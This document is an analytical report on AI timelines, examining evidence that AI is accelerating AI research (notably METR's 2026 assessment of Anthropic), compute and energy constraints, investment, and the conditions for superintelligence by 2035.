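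The shortage of chips is a separate problem. Most ideas in AI research need testing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If every useful idea needs a fixed amount of experimentation, a company that replaces a thousand researchers with a million AI copies will have most of them waiting for chips. But if extra thought can replace experiments, for instance by finding smaller tests that give the same answer, the copies can keep speeding up the work.

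Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether labour can substitute for computing power in AI research. They used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined the two from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model indicated that labour can substitute for computing power. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as AI models grow, they found that research needs both together. They had too little data to settle which model was right.

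Some better algorithms also work only on large models, so a company with a fixed supply of chips might discover them and be unable to use them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss this problem but suggest that companies may have found mainly improvements that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, companies would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller models.

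Eli Lifland expects automated researchers to make a similar shift, towards work that needs more thought and fewer experiments. He also notes that the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy. These effects matter because a company can use revenue from AI to buy more chips, and this slower feedback loop can continue even if r is below 1. In some simulations of the AI Futures Model, superintelligence follows a Superhuman AI Researcher within months, while in others the software explosion peters out and superintelligence arrives only after computing power increases.

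With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. His own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because of those omissions. Kokotajlo trusted this part of the model less than the part that predicts when coding will be automated. He thought better modelling would do more to settle how long this step would take than any evidence likely to appear in 2026.

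In the model, an earlier Automated Coder also tends to mean a faster explosion, because settings that make automation powerful before AI takes over coding tend to make it powerful afterward too. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. If an Automated Coder takes until the 2040s, companies will have accumulated enormous numbers of chips by then, which could make the explosion faster.

A note published by METR (2026) gives a fair idea of where the argument stood in July. In it, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list shortages of data, chips and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". Forecasters surveyed a year earlier thought a large acceleration unlikely. The median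 expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

### From AI research to everything else

Even an explosion in AI research might not produce superintelligence. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) challenges the common assumption that general superintelligence follows soon after AI automates AI research. Companies have concentrated on coding and AI research, where AI can try something, get a score and try again. But a lawyer negotiating a settlement or a manager reorganising a department rarely gets feedback and can't easily tell which decision caused the result.

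Cunningham and colleagues put this into their model by separating narrow ability, which improves algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow ability, so AI could become superhuman at making models train faster and score higher on tests while its broad ability improved slowly for lack of suitable data. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. Naam reports a large gap between AI's estimated time horizons on tests and those on companies' own research tasks, which also suggests that ability does not transfer easily, even within AI companies.

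The AI Futures Model does not resolve this objection. It simulates AI's ability to do AI research in detail, then converts the result into general ability using a method the AI Futures Project calls "very rough". Its dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence are therefore less reliable than its dates for an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher. In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues were also much less confident of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 than of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

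Kokotajlo considers two of AI's present limitations especially plausible: its need for huge amounts of data and its inability to keep learning on the job. He doubts that AI must overcome either to automate AI research, and he expects the greatly accelerated research to overcome both soon afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that an AI trying only to raise test scores might discover a method of learning from very few examples, which would then help in every other field.

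Human experts show that such learning is possible, since a good lawyer or manager needs only a few decades of experience. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would have to match these experts, but it would need no more data than they had if it learned as efficiently. Finding a new way to learn, however, is a different kind of research from making existing training cheaper. Progress is harder to score, and a promising method may show its value only after a long trial in the field it is meant for. If automated researchers turn out to be much better at cutting training costs than at finding new ways to learn, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI many years later.

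## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and how far should that move the dates?

AI is very likely speeding up AI research already, but estimates of how much faster it makes overall progress range from about 10% to 70%. The higher figure comes from METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026, which led several forecasters to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The study is good evidence for moving that milestone's date earlier, but much weaker evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

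### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's AI was improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the gain came from AI itself. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

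Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean for an event ten years away at the old pace, if progress stays at the new pace.

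| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 | Time to make ten years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 5.3 years |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 3.6 to 6.7 years |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 3.4 to 9.1 years |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 7.1 years |

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

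It is also unclear whether progress became steadily faster or jumped once. Anthropic's Mythos model scored so well that, as Mowshowitz concedes, someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and no change in the trend. The unreleased models in METR's data make that view hard to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. This matters for forecasts because a jump from one unusually strong model may not happen again, whereas a steeper trend brings every later milestone closer.

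METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for most of it, "perhaps" about 80%, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Progress can also speed up without automated research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

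### What Anthropic removed

Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check most of this, including the 80% figure, although readers can assess the benchmark trend themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast algorithms are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

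METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

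Anthropic also doesn't seem to have exaggerated its progress in public. In its public risk report in August, it stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

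The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. In its stock market filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

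### From "twice as fast" to 1.7

Forecasters need to know how much of the speed-up comes from AI, because only that part should grow as AI improves. At twice the old rate, each year brings an extra year's worth of progress. If AI supplies 80% of that extra progress, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.8 times the old rate.

Multiplying the two effects is more accurate than adding them, because a company with better tools and more staff benefits from both at once. AI then multiplies progress by 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else multiplies it by 1.15. Starting from the benchmark estimate of 1.9 gives 1.72 by adding and 1.67 by multiplying. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. For METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the two methods give about 1.2 to 2.6, before allowing for error in the 80%.

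A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires far more than a 1.7-fold uplift for researchers. Cotra estimates the uplift needed to double progress in three steps:

1. AI's abilities improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times, since the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
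2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it must increase by the square of the desired gain, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising merely to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the autumn of 2026 is therefore about ten.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. This would speed up research more than giving each researcher nine assistants, since ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work in a day as one. She writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

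Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about that size in October, when they said the best internal model made them 12 times as fast on average. But they answered informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, by clicking on emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt likewise asks Anthropic exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. The staff's figure of 12 could easily be close to Cotra's 10 by coincidence.

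### How the AI Futures Project used the estimate

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. A speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Model had also given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's August settings, which were the most aggressive in the group.

The group then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Most of these methods extend a recent trend and leave out any further speed-up from automation.

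| Method | Main assumption | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the growth of AI's research taste | Progress continues at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | The shift to higher levels of automation continues | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | Each point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
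| Extend the uplift that staff report | Uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

For the filtered model, the group kept its existing settings but counted only the simulation runs in which AI had sped up progress by as much as METR's figures imply. In most of these runs, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026, which is why the date is so early. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than in a typical run that matched only the November figure.

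Based on these results and their own judgment, the group's forecasters predicted in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, with a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks. Several of them use data from Anthropic, so if the company's recent progress is unusual or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several dates will be wrong for the same reason. Davidson's model assumes that an intelligence explosion is possible, so its result cannot be evidence that one will happen. The filtered model takes the figure of 1.7 as given, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3.

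To illustrate this last point with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 from AI, and METR was ten times as likely to publish these findings if the speed-up was that large as if it was smaller. The chance then rises to 29%, so the forecaster should give the filtered dates some weight but still treat a smaller speed-up as more likely. A forecaster who thinks the original 4% came from a faulty model should move further, and Lifland and colleagues evidently do. They suggest several possible faults but reach no firm conclusion.

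### Whether extra chips explain the gain

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, first published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. He changed his mind later in November. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that people are revising their forecasts too quickly.

Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. A model by Greenblatt implies that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's help to researchers stayed the same. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is extremely likely, because researchers made more productive by AI can each make good use of more chips, and a sensible company would supply them. He expects experimental compute to explain roughly as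 much of the acceleration as AI does.

Greenblatt's model doesn't fully support that conclusion. If progress has doubled and extra experiments account for a factor of 1.24, other causes must account for the remaining factor of 1.61. For chips and AI to matter equally, each would have to multiply progress by about 1.41, which would require experimental compute well above twice its trend level. METR saw internal data that might settle the question, but there is no public figure for Anthropic's experimental compute.

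If the increase did happen, AI may have caused it indirectly by making the extra chips worth using. That could partly reconcile METR's 80% with Tadepalli's view. But a company can move chips from other work to experiments only until none are left, and then it has to buy more. An acceleration that depends on adding chips to experiments is therefore less likely to keep compounding than one that comes from AI labour alone.

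### Whether a large uplift is plausible

Tadepalli also considers the reported uplift far too high. His first post showed that a 7-fold uplift would produce an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times. He now thinks an uplift that large would have absurd consequences, because it would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to giving up frontier AI.

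The 98% figure fits an assumption that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, because people duplicate each other's work. A company would then need 49 times as many researchers to work 7 times as fast. Equivalently, if each researcher became 7 times as fast, the company could keep one in 49 and still work at its original speed. At the 12-fold uplift in the Slack polls, it could lose over 99% of its researchers without slowing down.

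OpenAI asked its researchers about this trade. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, a team that keeps 60% of its people must work √(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 1.29 times as fast to break even. The answer about computing power gives nearly the same result. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 1.3 speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is higher than that, but not by much.

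The 1.3 underestimates AI's total help because it is measured against GPT-5.2, which was already useful for coding. If, for example, GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be with no AI, the total would be about 1.9, still far below 7. Asking people what they would give up is also better than asking for a multiple, because they have to consider a concrete choice. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple inflates the answers. Someone who answers "12 times" might hesitate to claim a productivity gain of 1,100%.

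Still, the survey covered OpenAI and METR studied Anthropic, so both results could be right if Anthropic's internal models are much more useful to researchers. If Anthropic's progress really has doubled but AI isn't doing much of the research, then a given amount of research effort must now improve AI more than it used to. That would also strengthen the feedback loop, though at a different point, as Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report*.

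### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

In two reports, OpenAI has published more detail about its research than Anthropic allowed METR to publish about Anthropic's. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI estimates its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

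The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows how uneven that work is. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives the results by type of task. Without human help, agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do all of these tasks.

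In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), the forum user Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's charts are evidence against METR's conclusion. They show that researchers' use of AI, measured by the amount of text the models process, has grown about tenfold since July. The number of lines of code changed per person has risen similarly, which, read naively, would mean staff are eight times as productive. But the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off.

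A shortage of chips for experiments could explain this pattern. Researchers might also be running fewer, larger or better-chosen experiments, in which case a flat count would hide real progress. Either way, the charts show that the measures closest to AI's daily use are a poor guide to the pace of discovery, which matters to OpenAI's customers and rivals and should matter to forecasters.

Google DeepMind's recent progress is harder to interpret. Tadepalli had assumed that stronger internal models would keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of everyone else, but in the autumn Google's Gemini 4 models largely closed the gap between the companies' public models. He takes this as evidence that AI's help with research is not yet decisive. He adds that the research-automation results in Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

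A week later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a different explanation. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their rapid release. He meant AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, not a loop that runs by itself. If he is right, Google caught up partly because of AI, so its success is not evidence that AI's help is small. But he gave no estimate of the effect, and an executive has obvious reasons to describe a run of successful products this way. Google's return does count against the idea that whichever company automates its research first will immediately leave the others behind.

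### What faster research implies for superintelligence

These disputes concern how soon AI will automate AI research. Davidson treats that separately from whether an intelligence explosion will follow. He made a large change to the first forecast, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He made only a moderate change to the second, after looking at each link in the feedback loop:

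- More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, because a moderate rise in AI's ability seems to have produced a large rise in labour.
- More labour produces more research, even without more chips. He thinks a doubling of progress rules out the view that a shortage of chips would cancel nearly all the benefit, but a shortage could still slow research later.
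- More research produces more capable AI. Here he has changed his mind only a little.

The second link depends heavily on Tadepalli's question about chips. If Anthropic doubled its pace without unusual growth in experimental compute, labour can replace chips to a considerable extent. If the company also greatly increased its experimental compute, its progress is poor evidence of what a million AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the details, and a year is too short to establish that progress could keep accelerating all the way to superintelligence.

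Davidson concludes that the question "still could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. Superintelligence would then arrive sooner, but not necessarily by 2027 or 2028.

METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon do so. Those signs support an early date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but the evidence for the acceleration comes mostly from tasks that a computer or another model can grade. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

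Tadepalli's most important objection is that none of this tests the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. Faster progress at Anthropic gives people who already doubted that step little reason to change their minds.

How far METR's findings should move someone's date for superintelligence therefore depends on what that person already thought about this step. Suppose two forecasters both raise their chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 from 20% to 50%. If that happens, one sees a 60% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would follow before the end of the year, and the other sees a 10% chance. The first forecaster's overall chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027 rises from 12% to 30%, and the second's from 2% to 5%. Both would give superintelligence a lower chance by that date, because it has to be far better than the experts.

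## What has to hold for a date such as 2035?

The year 2035 became a common date for superintelligence in 2024, when Sam Altman and the investor Masayoshi Son both made statements that pointed to it. Each has since named an earlier date, but 2035 is still a good year to test because it leaves time for shortages, a loss of investment or a political decision to change the outcome.

### Who said 2035, and who still does

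In September 2024, Altman said it was "possible" that superintelligence would arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Counting from that month, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 4,000 in September 2035. So 2035 is the late end of one reading of a vague phrase, and Altman never named that year or attached a probability to it. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, which means about 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*).

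Son, who runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, did name 2035. His date has moved a long way. In 2017 he expected machines to overtake human intelligence within three decades (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). He gave the 2035 date twice (AI News, 2024; Reuters, 2024, *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*). Quartz (2026) reports his latest date.

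| When Son spoke | What he expected | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Computers exceed human intelligence | 2047 |
| June and October 2024 | AI is 10,000 times smarter than humans | 2035 |
| June 2026 | Superintelligence | Mid-2028 |

Son told his audience in 2026 that he had deliberately restrained his ten-year estimate, and that in 2024 he had privately expected superintelligence in four years. That would be 2028, the same as his new date. If that account is accurate, 2035 was never his real forecast.

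Son chose the new date because people at OpenAI told him that one model is designing the next. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models but pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex. Early versions of that model helped OpenAI's engineers diagnose training runs and evaluate test results, which is much less than designing a successor. Later that month, Son told shareholders he would aim to achieve superintelligence in his seventies, according to Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026). He was 68, so that target gives him until about 2037.

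Eli Lifland's January 2026 median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was the forecast closest to 2035. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved well away from that date, giving the milestone at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. When *AI 2027* came out, other contributors to the scenario had medians for the intelligence explosion in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the scenario. The early-2030s medians from polls and prediction markets are mostly for AGI.

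None of these people now offers 2035 as a central date for superintelligence, but someone who finds 2028 too early and the surveys' 2050 too late might well settle on it. They would be assuming that computing power keeps growing, that investors keep paying for it, that AI improves at work that is hard to check, and that there is no years-long halt to development.

### Electricity and chips

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, as reported by Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Earlier that year, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 TWh for 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. It also projected that electricity use by AI-focused data centres would triple.

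Tripling the electricity used by AI data centres in five years would be fast for the electricity industry, but slow compared with the past growth of AI training runs. Suppose, for illustration, that chips do 40% more computation per unit of electricity each year. AI data centres could then do about 16 times as much computation in 2030 as in 2025 (3 × 1.4^5). If training runs kept growing three- to fourfold a year, they would be 243 to 1,024 times as large by 2030. Companies can close part of the gap by giving a larger share of their chips to the biggest training runs, but they cannot do that for long. If the IEA is roughly right, growth in training compute has to slow.

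This would delay superintelligence but need not push it past 2035. A forecaster might assume that training compute grows 3.5-fold a year and that better algorithms triple its value each year, so that effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year. A 16-fold rise in training compute over five years is only 1.74-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 5.2-fold a year, and five years of progress would take about seven. An event forecast for the end of 2031 would slip to early 2034. The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed the search for better algorithms.

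The projection already allows for some of the obstacles. The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the near term, but that growth could be faster later if investment relieves them. Electricity grids are the most visible bottleneck. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running at full capacity all year, they would use 438 TWh, nearly as much as every data centre in the world used in 2025. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than the market's current peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Developers will probably not build all of them.

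Some of the delay is administrative. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts over 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a grid connection, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centres. The agency estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these in the near term. Some American developers avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites an IEA estimate of 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity worldwide by 2030. But orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, creating another bottleneck.

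Electrical transformers are also scarce, as is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips. A company short of memory has to wait for manufacturers to expand, which takes years. But manufacturers and utilities can build a lot of factories and power lines in the nine years before 2035, so physical shortages are a stronger objection to forecasts that need enormous growth in computing power before 2030.

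### Investors' money

Technology companies spent over $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and the IEA thought spending could rise 75% in 2026, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). That would bring it to about $700 billion. Four more years of 75% growth would take annual spending to $6.6 trillion in 2030, which hardly anyone expects. The IEA's November report estimates about $4 trillion of spending by 2030. If that covers the five years from 2026, the average is $800 billion a year, a little above the 2026 figure, though the two estimates may not count the same things.

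Even Son, one of the most enthusiastic investors in AI, expects spending to grow more slowly. In July 2026 he said that AI would need $5 trillion of investment a year by 2040 and called questions about a bubble absurd (Stanciuc, 2026, *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*). Getting from $700 billion to $5 trillion in 14 years takes growth of about 15% a year, a fifth of the recent rate.

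Other investors became more nervous in the autumn. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall partly to worries about financing and about the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, but they do not show that companies have cut their orders for chips.

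If better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, the chips companies have already installed might be enough, and a collapse in funding in 2028 might hardly delay superintelligence. Otherwise, a date such as 2035 depends heavily on people continuing to pay for more chips.

### Work that is hard to check

Superintelligence by 2035 also requires AI to catch up on work that a computer cannot easily check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* roughly estimates this gap for software engineering. On tasks that are easy to check, AI's 50% time horizon seems to be around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though the author had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

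Together, these ratios put the horizon for ordinary company work 40- to 60-fold behind the horizon for easily checked work, a gap of between five and six doublings. If the horizon for ordinary work doubles every four months, it will reach the present level for easily checked work in about two years. If it doubles every seven months, it will take a little over three years, and either delay is compatible with 2035.

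That calculation depends on the gap staying roughly constant. The Redwood author sees no sign that the part of the gap between METR's tasks and company work is widening rapidly, but Ramez Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest that it is widening. All of these tasks are technical. Nobody has a comparable series for negotiating, managing people or judging which scientific questions matter, so this assumption has the least evidence for or against it.

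### A deliberate delay

The forecasters with the earliest dates are also among those asking governments to delay superintelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group doubts that people can hold off superintelligence forever but thinks they can slow it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

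By November the same forecasters, Lifland and colleagues, wanted faster action, starting with an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on course to make a Superhuman AI Researcher trustworthy, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and drafts a treaty that could delay superintelligence for decades. The paper acknowledges that nobody will adopt the treaty "tomorrow" and suggests reaching it in stages.

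Company leaders have also said they favour some kind of limit. Anthropic wrote that slowing down together "would likely be a good thing", but that one company acting alone would achieve little. According to Sanders, Altman said on the December podcast that governments would need to limit how intelligent models can become relative to people. A strict limit like this would rule out superintelligence while it lasted.

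These statements make a slowdown more plausible than it was in 2024, but no government has yet agreed to one. According to its blog, the AI Futures Project published proposals for American regulation in August, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. A law that requires testing or security measures might delay companies by months, but stopping them for years would take something much stronger, and probably Chinese cooperation.

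One reader of *AI 2040* doubted that politicians would get that far by 2028, because most of them treat AI and relations with China as separate subjects. The same reader thought the scenario had neglected a simpler possibility, that the American government takes over the AI companies. A takeover could slow development or speed it up, depending on the government's aims.

A short pause matters less for a 2035 date than for a 2027 one. A two-year pause would delay superintelligence from the end of 2030 to the end of 2032, still well before the end of 2035, but if it would otherwise arrive at the end of 2034, the same pause would delay it until the end of 2036. The delay could also be shorter than the pause, because companies might keep accumulating chips and make faster progress once they resumed.

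### A worked example

A forecaster can combine these judgments by putting a probability on each step. The numbers here are illustrative:

- 70% that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist by the end of 2032
- 60% that superintelligence would follow within three years of it
- 75% that no pause is long enough to push superintelligence past 2035

The chance of superintelligence by the end of 2035 is then 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.75, or about 32%, even though each step is more likely than not. Shortages of power or money would reduce the 70%, and the 60% as well if automated research needs many more chips. Poor progress on work that is hard to check would mainly reduce the 60%.

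| Superhuman AI Researcher by 2032 | Superintelligence within three years | No long pause | Superintelligence by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 75% | 32% |
| 70% | 90% | 75% | 47% |
| 70% | 30% | 75% | 16% |
| 90% | 60% | 75% | 41% |
| 70% | 60% | 90% | 38% |

People disagree most about the middle step, and raising its probability from 30% to 90% triples the overall probability. Lifland gave it 60% in December 2025, but he counted the three years from the arrival of an Automated Coder. His figure would presumably have been higher if he had counted from a Superhuman AI Researcher.

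The calculation leaves out some ways superintelligence could arrive by 2035. It counts only cases where superintelligence follows a Superhuman AI Researcher within three years, but if that AI arrives in 2028, superintelligence could take seven years and still come by 2035. If half of the 70% is for arrival by the end of 2028, and half of these early cases that miss the three-year window still reach superintelligence by 2035, that adds 7 percentage points before allowing for a pause. Superintelligence might also follow very quickly after a Superhuman AI Researcher that arrives in 2033 or later, or people and AI might build it together before AI can replace the research staff. If one of these happens in a tenth of the remaining 30%, it adds another 3 points. Together, these additions raise the probability before allowing for a pause from 42% to 52%, and the final answer from 32% to 39%.

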